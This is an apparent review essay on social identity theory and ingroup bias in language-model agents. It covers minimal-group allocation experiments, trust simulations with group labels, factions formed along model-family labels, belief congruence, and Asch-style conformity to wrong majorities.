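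The wording of the free version also mattered. When Chen deleted the sentence "you receive nothing either way" without changing the payoffs, the proportion of answers that gave one candidate everything fell from more than half to a quarter. Adding the option to keep points reduced it to zero. In Chen's interpretation, a free split "invites the model to act out its group membership". This resembles the old objection that Tajfel's booklets hinted at what participants should do.

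Chen states that in every published minimal group study of language models, the model could give without losing anything. Leng and Yuan's experiment is an exception, since GPT-4 lost points by being generous in four of the five games. In each of those four, it was generous to ingroup partners at least 40 percentage points more often than to outgroup partners. The group label can therefore still matter when giving means losing points. The two results are not directly comparable, though, because GPT-4 had only two options, and a mild preference can decide such a choice every time.

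Most models showed some label effect even in Chen's costly version, which modestly supports the theory. Its basic claim is that an arbitrary label can be enough to produce favouritism, even if the effect is small. The free version is closer to Tajfel's experiments, and in Turner's later study people still favoured their group when giving cost them something.

Unlike Tajfel's matrices, neither version can separate a preference for ingroup gain from a preference for a lead over the outgroup. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) also adapts the minimal group task for agents, using structured trade-offs between payoffs. Chen describes the paper as tracking bias on Tajfel's matrices over time.

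### How much depends on the wording

Chen repeated the experiment with four wordings of the prompt: the original, plain prose, a compressed list of facts, and a version that says "team" instead of "group". When giving was free, the label effect varied by 3 to 5 points across the wordings. The word "team" alone raised it to the 10-point maximum on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Terra.

The history effect under a cost was also sensitive to wording. Putting the same information in plain prose reduced it from 3.77 to −0.10 on GPT-4.1-mini, which had been the clearest example of a history effect, and from 2.45 to 0.58 on GPT-4o. Nine of the stronger models had a history effect above 2 points under every wording, and Chen makes the strong form of the claim only for them. The small label effect under a cost was more stable than either of these results.

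The sample also has limits. Fifteen of the eighteen models come from one company, and Chen did not run the most capable Claude model. Each condition had only four to eight societies. Chen repeated parts of the experiment with new random seeds and at lower temperatures, which make a model's answers less varied, and the direction of the results did not change.

### What the agents learn from the history

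The history effect grew with the number of rounds. It reached its maximum after two rounds for GPT-5.6 Terra and after five for GPT-5.4, and was still rising after ten for GPT-4.1. The label effect, measured without any history, stayed flat. The history effect was smaller in larger societies, and it was larger for members of a minority of three (5.8 points) than for members of a majority of nine (4.3 points).

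The effect also extends to strangers. Chen introduced two newcomers who appeared in the log only once, with their groups and a note that neither had interacted with anyone. The agent therefore could not have been rewarding them for anything they had done. On GPT-4.1-mini, the history still raised favouritism between these newcomers by 3.49 points, almost as much as between familiar peers.

When Chen hid the labels from agents that had a history, many still favoured their ingroup. The agents could still identify each peer's group from the log, so to test whether the bias would last without that information, Chen gave the same two candidates new handles that the agent could not match to the log. With the labels still hidden, favouritism fell to about zero on fourteen of the fifteen OpenAI models and from 6.58 points to 0.11 on Claude Haiku 4.5.

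With the labels visible, the new handles made no difference on eleven models and shifted the rest by at most 1.4 points. An agent therefore needs either a label or a recognisable individual to favour one side. Chen argues that earlier work mistook recognition for a lasting bias, citing Lee, who ran a 500-turn simulation with labels visible or hidden.

To find out what information agents use from the log, Chen replaced the real histories with scripted ones. In the first script, each group favours itself. In the second, the agent's own group favours the other group, and in the third, everyone splits evenly. In the fourth, groups still favour themselves, but the ingroup candidate has always been stingy to the agent and the outgroup candidate has always been generous. The last two use past allocations from the first script, but one shows the agent only other agents' allocations and the other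 shows only its own. The table gives favouritism in the costly version with the labels hidden.

| Model | Groups favour themselves | Own group favours the other | Even splits | Stingy insider, generous outsider | Only others' past | Only own past |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.97 | −5.04 | 1.15 | 4.31 | 4.21 | 5.07 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | −6.44 | 0.76 | −1.62 | 5.84 | 5.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | −9.01 | 0.24 | −8.85 | 8.43 | 6.33 |
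| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | −6.72 | 0.02 | −7.51 | 4.96 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | −5.44 | 0.85 | −0.24 | 6.52 | 5.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | −5.91 | 0.03 | −4.80 | 3.63 | 1.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | −3.23 | 0.00 | −4.02 | 0.65 | −0.28 |

The paper's most important result is that all eighteen models gave more to the outgroup candidate after a history in which their own group had favoured the other side. This reversal also removes much of the concern about training data, because a model that was only repeating what it had read about minimal groups would favour its ingroup whatever the history.

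After a history of even splits, favouritism was close to zero on most models. On five of the OpenAI models, it was between 1.1 and 1.6 points, above the one-point limit Chen uses elsewhere for negligible effects. A small preference for the ingroup may therefore remain after an egalitarian example.

The script with the stingy insider separates an individual's record from the group's. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models favoured the generous outsider, while the four smallest still favoured the stingy insider. When Chen showed the labels, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o went back to slightly favouring their own group, so in these two models the label can offset what the agent knows about the person.

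Three of the models had almost no label effect, but the scripts show that they are not indifferent to groups. GPT-6 Astra, the newest OpenAI model in the sample, split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies in societies with real histories, yet it favoured its ingroup by 5.61 points after reading about groups that favour themselves. It responded to other agents' behaviour but hardly at all to a record of its own. It stayed fair in the societies with real histories because every agent opened with an even split and then saw only even splits.

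Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved similarly. It split evenly from the first round but followed a biased script in either direction. Claude Opus 5.5 copied favouritism towards the other group (−3.23) but barely copied favouritism towards its own (0.83). It also repaid the generous outsider. Chen describes this as a built-in reluctance to favour its own side. All three models can look unbiased in a single allocation, so a developer who tests only that case would not learn how two of them behave among biased agents.

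### Conformity or reciprocity?

Chen concludes that the agents have no fixed attachment to their group and instead conform to the behaviour they have observed. They use the group label to extend that behaviour to strangers, and disregard the label when they know enough about an individual. The reversal is strong evidence against a fixed preference but weaker evidence for conformity, because most of the behaviour an agent observes is also how others have treated it.

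In a typical log entry, A7 gives "you" four points and A2 six. An agent whose own group favours the other side has read about a norm of outgroup favouritism, but it has also received few points from fellow members, so giving them little in return could be ordinary reciprocity. The success of the generous outsider shows that many of the models respond strongly to how an individual has treated them.

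Reciprocity cannot explain all of this favouritism, because GPT-4.1 favoured its ingroup by 5.36 points when it saw only its own past allocations, which contain no favours to return. That looks more like consistency with its own past choices than conformity to the group. The newcomers had done nothing for the agent either, although it might expect future favours from them, which is how Yamagishi explained favouritism in people. Showing the agent a log of allocations only among other agents would separate the effect of observing a norm from the effect of benefiting from it.

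Chen also tested some predictions of the conformity explanation in new situations. In one, two members of an agent's own group targeted it for five rounds while the rest of the group went along. Afterwards, agents reported much weaker identification with their group, and on twelve of fifteen models they gave far less even to members who had taken no part. Chen then tried three remedies. On GPT-5.6 Terra, favouritism fifteen rounds after the betrayal was 2.3 points with no remedy, 6.1 if the offenders apologised, 6.9 if they returned the points, and 9.3 if the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. This fits the idea that agents respond to signals about what the group accepts.

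Another prediction failed. Chen expected an agent to treat other members of its group better after one member won a prize and shared it with the group, because the agent would see that member's generosity. In all but the two smallest models, giving to those other members changed by no more than 0.15 points. Chen suggests that agents infer a norm from repeated behaviour rather than from one act. This is plausible, but Chen proposed it after seeing the result.

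### Deviant members and richer groups

Social identity theory makes its own predictions about these societies. People often judge a misbehaving member of their own group more harshly than an outsider who does the same thing, which is called the black sheep effect. The theory can explain this as a reaction to the damage the member does to the group's standing.

In Chen's test, an agent learned that a member of its own group or of the other group had cheated. Fourteen of the fifteen OpenAI models gave a cheating ingroup member nothing, and on most models nearly every agent gave up a point to disavow the cheater. But the models were no harsher on ingroup cheaters than on outgroup cheaters, and the GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models, the other small models and o3 gave ingroup cheaters 1 to 4.3 points more. Favouritism towards the rest of the group changed by less than one point on fourteen models.

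GPT-4 was also lenient towards its ingroup in Leng and Yuan's experiment. Among partners whose choices had hurt it, the model punished 12.5 per cent of those in its ingroup and 47.3 per cent of those in the outgroup. Neither study shows any sign of a black sheep effect. Leniency towards a fellow member is itself a form of ingroup favouritism, which makes this result less damaging to the theory. Chen's measure also has a floor, because a model that gives nothing to either cheat cannot treat one of them worse.

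Under social identity theory, a threat from the other group should also increase favouritism. When Chen had the other group mistreat the agent's group for five rounds, favouritism rose by 2.4 points on GPT-4o, fell by 2.0 on GPT-5.1 and showed no general change across models. Retaliation would also predict an increase, so the results are hard to explain on either account.

The theory also predicts that members of a low-status group will often leave if they can. To test this, Chen created three groups of four agents with very different amounts of public wealth. The poorest members had 0 to 10 points and the richest had 100 to 110. After ten rounds, every agent could join another group for free and keep its wealth.

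Chen made 2,304 offers, and almost none were accepted. On eight of the fifteen models nobody accepted, and on six others at most 10 per cent did. Among the poor, between 0 and 8 per cent moved up. Most of those who declined cited loyalty in return for past support, for example that fellow members had "consistently reciprocated my support".

Poverty may not have given these agents a reason to leave. Moving would not have changed their own wealth, and the rich groups were less generous to their members. On GPT-4.1, favouritism was 1.2 points in the rich group and 5.5 in the poor one, and on eleven models the poor group gained more wealth than the rich group over the ten rounds. A poor agent trying only to maximise its future points might well have stayed. Social identity theory concerns people who are unhappy with their group's standing, and a log full of favours from fellow members is unlikely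 to produce such unhappiness.

For agents running on the weaker models, an invitation from the richest other group had a much larger effect on whether they moved than that group's wealth did. All the GPT-4o-mini agents and 93 per cent of the GPT-4o agents moved when invited, compared with no more than 3 per cent of agents on six of the stronger OpenAI models and 2 per cent of those on the Claude models.

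### Norms within self-categorization theory

A defender of the theory could accept nearly all of Chen's results and still reject the conclusion. In self-categorization theory, group members adopt norms that need not include favouring one another and could include generosity to outsiders. Conformity would then be how a social identity affects behaviour, not an alternative to having one. Attachment to a group is also not fixed in the theory, because context determines which identity matters.

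One of Chen's findings partly supports this reply. After agents had moved to a new group, they divided points between two strangers, one with the old group's label and one with the new group's. Agents on fourteen of the fifteen models favoured the new label. If they had only learned to give points to Gold, they would have kept favouring Gold. They must have been using a rule about whichever group they were in at the time. In that limited sense, the model's own membership matters, and copying the most frequent recipient in the log is not enough to explain its choice.

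GPT-4.1-mini showed less favouritism when the list of agents included everyone's wealth (4.0 points, compared with 6.7 without it). Turner would expect a group label to lose influence when the situation offers another meaningful way to tell people apart. However, the model might also have followed a fairness norm and shifted some points to poor agents, without recategorizing anyone.

If any behaviour that an agent picks up from its group counts as an expression of identity, as this reply implies, social identity theory predicts the same things as Chen's account and adds little to it. The motive for positive distinctiveness would set the theory apart, because an agent that wanted its group to compare well should follow an example of favouring its own side more readily than an example of favouring the other.

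Chen's scripts allow a rough test of this. If an agent only copies, favouritism should be about equally strong in either direction, so the two scores should average about zero. For GPT-4.1 they are 6.42 and −6.44, which average −0.01. Across all fifteen OpenAI models, the averages lie between about −0.6 and 0.6 points. The test assumes that the two scripts are equally forceful examples, and averages of this size could still include a small attachment to the group. Claude Haiku 4.5 comes closest to the predicted own-group favouritism, with an average of 0.9. Claude Opus 5.5 has an average of −1.2, so it followed its group more readily in helping the other side than in helping its own.

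## Whom agents help when group labels are visible

Chen tested agents one decision at a time, after their societies had formed. In other studies, agents keep interacting, and the researchers switch the group labels on or off for a whole run. If salience affects language models as Turner said it affects people, agents should favour their group only when something in the situation makes that group salient.

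### Friendly acts and trust scores

Lee ran 360 simulations with six open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each simulation had ten Kappa agents and ten Tilon agents and lasted 500 turns. On each turn, the program picked an agent and a random partner, and the agent chose to compliment, cooperate, offer an alliance, stay neutral, gossip or criticise. Because the pairing was random, agents could favour their own group only by treating its members better, not by seeking them out.

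Lee ran each model 20 times in each of three conditions. In the first, the prompt never showed the partner's group. In the second, it showed everyone's group. The third also showed everyone's group but limited how often an agent could cooperate or offer an alliance.

The simulation scores each agent's trust in every other agent from 0 to 1, starting at 0.5. A compliment adds 0.15, cooperation 0.20 and an alliance offer 0.10, and all three raise trust in both directions. Criticism subtracts 0.15 and gossip 0.05, while a neutral response changes nothing. The models do not set these numbers, but they receive their current scores before each action.

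Lee reports the per-turn difference, which is how much more trust an average action adds when the partner is in the ingroup, and the trust gap, which is the difference between average trust in the ingroup and in the outgroup after 500 turns. Qwen3 complimented ingroup partners 14.6 percentage points more often than outgroup partners, and cooperated with ingroup partners 15.8 points more often. A compliment adds 0.15 to trust and cooperating adds 0.20, so Qwen3's per-turn difference from these two actions is 0.146 × 0.15 + 0.158 × 0.20, or about 0.054.

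| Model | Per-turn difference, labels visible | Trust gap, labels hidden | Trust gap, labels visible | Trust gap, visible and scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.054 | −0.003 | 0.100 | 0.062 |
| Falcon 3 | 0.021 | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.043 |
| Mistral NeMo | 0.022 | −0.003 | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.019 | −0.002 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.018 | −0.006 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.011 | −0.005 | 0.014 | 0.000 |

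All six models treated their own group better when the labels were visible, but the trust gap was close to zero in every model when they were hidden.

The per-turn difference measures the models' behaviour better than the trust gap, which also depends on the simulation rules Lee wrote. With different rules, the same behaviour would produce a larger or smaller gap. Lee makes this point too, and warns that the study's effect sizes, which reach 4.52 standard deviations, are not comparable with conventional ones. Each effect size is the bias divided by the variation between matched runs, which is small.

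Lee describes the per-turn differences as compounding over 500 turns, but adding them up is enough to account for the gaps. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, so each pair met about 2.6 times. For Qwen3, 2.6 meetings at 0.054 each would add up to about 0.14, more than the actual gap of 0.100. The sum also exceeds the actual gap for the other five models.

The gap seems unlikely to keep growing in longer runs, although Lee expects it to because it was still rising at turn 500. Under the simulation's rules, trust cannot exceed 1, neutral responses never lower it, and four compliments are enough to raise a score from 0.5 to the maximum. The models also hardly ever criticised or gossiped. If the agents kept behaving this way, trust in the outgroup would eventually reach the maximum too, and the gap would close.

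The agents discriminated by withholding friendly acts, without becoming more hostile. Falcon's average trust was 0.671 when labels were hidden, which serves as the identity-neutral baseline. When labels were visible, trust was almost unchanged within groups, at 0.670, but fell to 0.624 between groups. In the human experiments that Balliet and colleagues pooled, the bias came mainly from better treatment of the ingroup. Llama 3.1 both favored the ingroup and disfavored the outgroup. It complimented about 85 per cent of all partners when labels were hidden, compared with about 91 per cent of ingroup partners and 79 per cent of outgroup partners when labels were visible.

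### Is it salience?

The near-zero gaps with hidden labels are weak evidence about salience, because the agents did not know their partners' groups. Kappa agents had even ID numbers and Tilon agents had odd ones, but the prompt never explained this pattern. The bias Chen found with labels hidden came from agents recognising individuals.

Another condition is closer to what Turner meant. In the main runs, each prompt contained up to 21 group labels because the list of trust scores showed every agent's group. Lee removed the labels from the list, leaving only those of the agent and its partner. The prompt still contained all the information the agent needed to discriminate, but the category was less prominent. The bias fell in all six models, to between 34 per cent of its earlier size in Llama 3.1 and 80 per cent in Mistral, although the fall in OLMo could be due to chance.

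This is consistent with the idea that a more accessible category has more influence. It doesn't test fit, the other half of Turner's account, because Kappa and Tilon agents never behaved differently from each other.

A simpler explanation is that the prompt hinted at what to do. Just before each choice, the agent read "Your group" and "Target's group", much as Tajfel's participants saw group labels beside every payoff matrix. Lee tried to rule this out with another 360 runs, in which the prompt stated explicitly that group cohesion could bring advantages and that competition between groups mattered. If agents were following a hint, this stronger one should have increased the bias, but the bias was smaller in four of the six models.

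But three of those four, Llama, Mistral and Gemma, responded to the new prompt by complimenting nearly everyone, on 98 to 99 per cent of turns. That left almost no room to treat the groups differently, so the result does not rule out a hint in the original labels. Under the explicit prompt, Qwen3 also began to gossip, a form of hostility that had not appeared under the neutral prompt, and it did so more often when its partner was from the other group.

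Lee also recorded a one-sentence reason for each action. With labels visible, between 7 and 31 per cent of the reasons mentioned Kappa or Tilon, depending on the model. Qwen3 justified one neutral response with "Since we are from rival groups", though the neutral prompt did not describe the groups as rivals. Lee takes the reasons as evidence of "deliberate social-category processing". However, the required format puts the reason after the action and the message, so the model has already chosen by the time it writes the reason. The reasons show that the models can use the labels to justify a choice, but they are weaker evidence about how the models made it.

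### What an audit would miss

Lee argues that a standard audit of these agents would find nothing wrong. In Llama 3.1, making the labels visible changed the share of each type of action by no more than 0.6 percentage points. An auditor who counted compliments and criticisms would see almost the same totals, even though the compliments had moved from one group to the other. In some other models the shares shifted by up to 10 percentage points, but neither criticism nor gossip increased in any of them.

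The point is sound but limited, because the log also records who received each action, and an auditor who sorts it by the recipient's group will find the bias immediately. This is harder in a real system, where the auditor may not know which of the agents' many attributes to sort by.

*Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) models 100 learning agents that exchange opinions and revise their trust in each other. The agents are equations rather than language models, although a language model revised its opinions and trust roughly as the equations predict. Each agent has an arbitrary label, A or B. Some are biased, meaning that they overestimate how much they agree with messages from their own group and underestimate how much they agree with messages from the other.

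The outcome depended on both how common and how strong the bias was. When half the agents had a strong bias, trust followed the labels but opinions did not. When all of them had a bias half as strong, opinions split along the labels too. With no bias at all, the population still divided into two hostile camps, but these were unrelated to the labels. An auditor therefore could not predict which outcome would occur from a precise measurement of one agent's bias. Nobody has yet tested whether populations of language models divide in the same way.

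### Scarcity and realistic conflict

According to realistic conflict theory, developed by Muzafer Sherif and Donald Campbell, groups become hostile when they compete for something only one can have. In the theory's best-known study, Sherif and his colleagues divided boys at a summer camp into two groups and had them compete in a tournament for prizes. The groups were soon insulting each other and raiding each other's cabins.

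Lee's third condition was meant to test this theory. Each agent could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of its own turns, and the prompt showed how many of these actions it had left. If the agent tried to exceed the limit, the program changed its action to neutral. The theory would predict more bias, but the trust gap shrank in all six models, though only slightly in Falcon and Gemma.

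The cap may account for much of OLMo's result. OLMo cooperated on 68 per cent of turns without the cap and about 23 per cent with it, and its preference for cooperating with the ingroup fell from 6.3 percentage points to 0.5. Under the cap, an agent could still have favoured its own group by saving its two actions for ingroup partners, but that would have required planning ahead. Falcon behaved more like an agent doing this. With the cap, it offered alliances to 10.4 per cent of ingroup partners and 1.7 per cent of outgroup partners, a wider difference than without the cap.

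The cap cannot explain the results for Llama and Mistral in the same way, because they rarely chose the capped actions. Instead, their compliments rose from about 85 to 93 per cent of turns in Llama and from about 73 to 89 per cent in Mistral, which left less room to treat the groups differently. Gemma's rate of compliments and its bias both barely changed. Qwen3 probably combines both effects, since its bias fell in cooperation, which was capped, and in compliments, which were not.

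The condition that rationed helpful acts did not put the groups in conflict. Each agent had its own budget, and neither group could gain by taking from the other. Lee acknowledges that this differs from Sherif's competition for prizes. The result suggests that rationing alone does not increase bias, but it is not good evidence against realistic conflict theory.

A more direct test suggests otherwise. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) simulated societies of language model agents and separately varied threats to their material conditions and to their values. Material threats directly increased hostility. Threats to values had a weaker effect, through ingroup bias, and only when there was no material threat. In these societies, competition over interests mattered more than the identity processes at the centre of social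 identity theory. Friendly contact between the groups limited escalation.

### Labels that name the model

Many real systems combine models from several companies, and each agent may see which models the others are. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) tested whether this information divides a group. They used 9, 12 or 25 agents drawn from up to five families of open models, including Gemma, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

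The agents played two games. In Leader Election, they voted each round until one candidate had at least three-quarters of the votes. In Exclusion, they voted to remove one agent at a time, by a two-thirds majority, until only a few remained. Each round, every agent sent its vote and a short message to two others of its choice. The group succeeded or failed together, and the instructions did not mention forming alliances.

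To find factions, the researchers measured how often an agent's next vote matched the vote another agent had just sent it. They used a standard algorithm to group agents that tended to agree into clusters, then scored how closely the clusters matched the labels. The score is about 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. A configuration counted as factional only if its clusters followed the labels and agents agreed more with peers who shared their label.

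Both games used three group sizes and families of equal or unequal size, which makes twelve configurations. Each configuration was repeated 50 times with no labels, 50 times with true labels and 50 times with false labels. Factions appeared in all 24 experiments with true or false labels and in none of the 12 without labels. The scores without labels were at most 0.08. With true labels, they ranged from 0.24 to 0.53 in Leader Election and from 0.55 to 0.76 in Exclusion.

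The false labels are the most informative control. Two Qwen models have similar training, so they may agree because they write and reason alike. When the labels are true, an experimenter cannot distinguish the effect of this similarity from the effect of the label. Del Giudice and colleagues therefore shuffled the labels, so that an agent running on Qwen, and every other agent, might be told that it was Gemma. If similarity caused the factions, they should still have followed the true families, but they followed the false labels in all twelve experiments. They also matched the true families in two of the nine-agent experiments, where the shuffle could not fully separate labels from families.

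In the runs without labels, agents from the same family did not group together, which supports the same conclusion. These runs are a stronger test than Lee's hidden condition, because similar reasoning or style might have led them to do so.

The labels might matter because of what models have learned about Qwen or Gemma, so the researchers replaced the family names with colours such as teal and coral, which turned the families into minimal groups. Factions formed in every experiment, and scores in Exclusion reached 0.95.

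| Task | Agents | Success, no labels | Success, true labels | Success, false labels | Rounds, no labels | Rounds, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election | 9 | 100% | 96% | 97% | 6.9 | 9.8 |
| Leader Election | 12 | 99% | 86% | 96% | 7.2 | 10.5 |
| Leader Election | 25 | 99% | 84% | 85% | 7.9 | 10.9 |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% | 89% | 95% | 12.0 | 13.9 |
| Exclusion | 12 | 83% | 50% | 58% | 17.3 | 18.8 |
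| Science questions | 9 | 82% | 75% | 72% | 8.4 | 11.0 |
| Science questions | 12 | 72% | 64% | 62% | 12.6 | 14.5 |

The factions hurt the groups' performance. Across the two games, true labels lowered the average success rate from 96 to 81 per cent, leaving out the 25-agent Exclusion games, which almost always failed. Groups with true labels also took about 30 per cent more rounds and generated 55 per cent more text. In a third task, the agents elected a representative to answer a graduate-level science question. Labelled groups gave fewer correct answers, sometimes because the representative answered wrongly and sometimes because the group never agreed on one.

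These results show that labels can divide a group, but they don't establish that agents prefer their own kind. To get others to agree on a name, an agent needs some basis for a coalition, and labels were almost the only information the agents had about their peers. In one election, an agent that had been told it was Gemma described the contest as "the Qwen-led coalition" against "a unified GPT front" and urged others to join the GPT side. It was using the labels to organise other agents into blocs that didn't match its own label.

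The researchers describe the games as having no stakes for individual agents, but the Exclusion prompt is ambiguous about this. Agents are told "You WIN the game" if few enough agents remain, but not whether a removed agent also wins. An agent that assumed it had to survive would have a reason to seek allies, and a shared label is an obvious way to find them. This may be why the factions were stronger in Exclusion than in Leader Election.

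For a developer, the remedy is the same under either explanation. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding the model's family from the agents while keeping it available to the software that coordinates them.

### Shared beliefs and shared categories

In the experiments above, agents knew little about each other apart from a label. In *Mind the (Belief) Gap*, Borah, Houalla and Mihalcea (2025) also let agents learn whether others agreed with them. They adapted a 1966 experiment by Milton Rokeach and Louis Mezei, in which a participant discussed a topic with four people. Two shared the participant's race and two did not, and in each pair one agreed with the participant and one disagreed. The participant then chose two of the four to have coffee with or, in another version, to work with.

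A participant choosing at random from the six possible pairs would pick the two who agreed in about 17 per cent of cases. People picked that pair in 20 to 40 per cent of cases when choosing company for coffee, and in about 60 per cent when choosing co-workers. Language models picked it more often, averaging 93 per cent for GPT-3.5, 67 per cent for Qwen 2.5 and 66 per cent for Llama 3.

The preference for agreement remained strong when Borah and colleagues replaced race with age, gender or minimal groups called A and B. Training that discourages racial discrimination could have produced the result for race, since a model may avoid choosing by race whatever it would otherwise do. That explanation does not fit the minimal groups, because there is no taboo against favouring Group A.

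According to Rokeach's belief congruence theory, people like those who share their beliefs, and much apparent prejudice comes from assuming that outsiders do not. Later researchers questioned how widely this holds, especially where prejudice is built into institutions. Billig and Tajfel tried to rule out this explanation for minimal groups by assigning people to them at random. No comparable result has ruled it out in the studies of language models, where an agent told only that its partner is a Kappa may behave as though Kappas think alike.

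A defender of self-categorization theory could reply that people who agree also form a social category. After a discussion of whether to abolish fraternities, the division between supporters and opponents fits what people have just said, while race does not. On this view, the agents did choose their ingroup, but the researchers had misidentified it. This is consistent with Turner's account of fit, but if any similarity can count as a group, the theory can explain the result whether agents choose by race or by opinion.

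False labels like those in the model-family study could separate the two explanations. Researchers could tell an agent that a partner is on its side of the debate, then have that partner argue for the other side. The group category would explain the agent's choice if it still chose the partner, and belief would explain it if it did not.

For now, the result limits how far the label experiments generalise. A label had a large effect when agents had almost nothing else to judge by, and a much smaller one when they knew what their partners thought. Similarly, a generous record often outweighed the label in Chen's experiment.

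A preference for shared beliefs can also lead agents to consult less accurate sources. In another experiment by Borah and colleagues, agents with political personas could consult one of two sources on a non-political pattern-recognition task. One source usually shared the agent's politics but was right half the time, while the other usually disagreed with the agent politically but was right 80 per cent of the time. The agents chose the politically similar source in 72 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Each agent had only 20 trials to learn about four sources, so some may never have noticed which were more accurate.

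## Whose answers a model accepts

Group bias can show up as errors when a question has a correct answer. Researchers can have several participants agree on a wrong answer, vary the group those participants belong to, and count how often a model switches from the correct answer to theirs.

### How people respond to a wrong majority

Solomon Asch developed this method in the 1950s. *The line between conformity and resistance* (Jetten and Hornsey, 2014) describes how each participant had to say which of three lines matched a fourth, after hearing several other people, all working for Asch, name the same wrong line. People judging alone made mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time. When the group was wrong, participants' error rate was 36.8 per cent, according to *The power of social influence*, which also gives an average of 25 per cent for 44 close replications. Some of those who conformed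 said afterwards that they hadn't wanted to look foolish, while others had decided that so many people could not be mistaken.

Asch's groups had no labels. Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues (1990), in *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are*, gave the task to psychology students and introduced the other three people as either fellow psychology students or students of ancient history. Some participants answered aloud and others wrote their answers down privately. A study guide, InThinking's *Abrams et al (1990)*, reports how many of the group's nine wrong answers people followed on average, which gives these rates:

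| How participants answered | Ingroup majority | Outgroup majority |
|---|---|---|
| Aloud | 58% | 8% |
| In private | 33% | 26% |

Soffer and colleagues present the overall rate of 32 per cent as a baseline without group identity, but it is the average of all four conditions, and the majority was labelled in every one. Asch's result and its replications are a better guide to that baseline.

The group made a large difference only when people answered aloud. In private, the two rates did not differ significantly. Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity*, distinguish compliance, in which people agree publicly without changing their minds, from acceptance, in which they come to believe the group. Most of the group effect in the table looks like compliance. Abrams and colleagues concluded that being watched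 pressures people only when the watchers belong to their own group.

Self-categorization theory also predicts that people will accept the answers of fellow group members. Spears (2021), in *Social Influence and Group Identity*, attributes this to people's expectation that fellow members see the world as they do. The small difference in private answers weakly supports the prediction. However, Sowden and colleagues point out that participants who wrote their answers while everyone else spoke may have felt like outsiders, which would have reduced the ingroup's influence.

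Other experiments have found much smaller effects. In *Peer influence* (2013), Stallen, Smidts and Sanfey showed 24 people another person's estimate of a number of dots. Participants matched the estimate in 67.8 per cent of trials when it came from an ingroup member and 65.4 per cent when it came from an outgroup member.

### Seven peers with the same wrong answer

Soffer and colleagues adapted Asch's method for 12 instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Their nine tasks included a text version of the line comparison, science questions and logic puzzles. A model first answered each question alone. If it was right, the researchers asked again in a new conversation that listed scripted answers from seven fictional participants, who all chose the same wrong letter.

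They then calculated

conformity rate = trials in which the model gave the majority's wrong answer / trials on questions it had answered correctly alone

With no labels, the rate was 13.3 per cent. The table shows the rates with three kinds of group.

| Groups | Ingroup majority | Outgroup majority |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI assistants and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| The model's own family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
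| Average | 16.7% | 7.6% |

On average, an ingroup majority raised conformity by 3.5 points and an outgroup majority lowered it by 5.6. The rise was not statistically significant for model families, mainly because of Llama-3.2-3B. That model followed an unlabelled majority in 40.8 per cent of trials and conformed less when the prompt contained any group label.

The arbitrary colours reduced conformity the most, by about two-thirds. Colour is unrelated to whether someone knows science, so this result supports the theory's claim that an arbitrary label can be enough to produce bias. The result for model families also suggests that the models were not simply judging ability. They gave less weight to a GPT majority than to seven participants they knew nothing about, although GPT models are generally stronger than small open models.

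Chen's account, in which agents copy the behaviour of their own group, fits the models' higher conformity to an ingroup majority. It does not by itself explain why they conformed less to an outgroup majority than in the unlabelled baseline.

Resisting an outgroup majority improved accuracy in these tests because the majority was always wrong. A model that gives less weight to an answer because it comes from Group Green would presumably do the same when Group Green is right.

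Soffer and colleagues conclude that the effect is much smaller in models than in people. This is true for people who answered aloud, whose two rates differed by 50 points, compared with 9 for the models. But a model in this test replies once to scripted peers who never react to its answer, so people who answered in private may be a better comparison. Their rates differed by only about 7 points, though this estimate is imprecise because it comes from about a dozen people in each condition.

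### AI and human majorities

The pattern was different when the majority was labelled as AI or human. Models followed an AI majority more often than an unlabelled one, but they did not follow a human majority significantly less often (11.8 per cent, against 13.3 per cent for an unlabelled one). In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang and colleagues similarly found that agents' bias in allocating payoffs disappeared when the prompt described the other group as human.

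Soffer and colleagues offer two explanations. Developers train models to take human input seriously, which could keep the models from discounting human answers as they usually would. Or the models may have assumed the unlabelled participants were human, so adding the label changed little. In that case, the baseline would not be neutral for the other groups either, but the difference between ingroup and outgroup majorities does not depend on the baseline.

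In the direct comparison, models followed an AI majority 5.6 points more often than a human one. This is evidence against explaining conformity as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users that models can acquire when trained on people's preferences. A model trained to please people should follow human majorities most. But the difference may reflect a judgement that AI assistants are better than people at exam questions, rather than favouritism. The colour labels avoid this problem because they give no information about competence.

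### When one peer gives the right answer

In Asch's experiments, a single ally (someone else who gave the right answer) reduced conformity to about 5.5 per cent. An unlabelled ally did not reduce the models' average conformity, which went from 13.3 to 14.1 per cent, a change that could be due to chance. All four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less with an ally, while five smaller ones conformed more. The smaller models mostly gave up the wrong answer only when the correct peers were close to outnumbering the incorrect ones.

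Soffer and colleagues then assigned the ally to a group. The table shows average conformity for the three kinds of group, when the models answered immediately and when they were instructed to explain their reasoning first.

| Majority | Ally | Immediate answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | None | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Ingroup | None | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Ingroup | Ingroup | 16.4% | 7.1% |
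| Ingroup | Outgroup | 21.4% | 8.0% |
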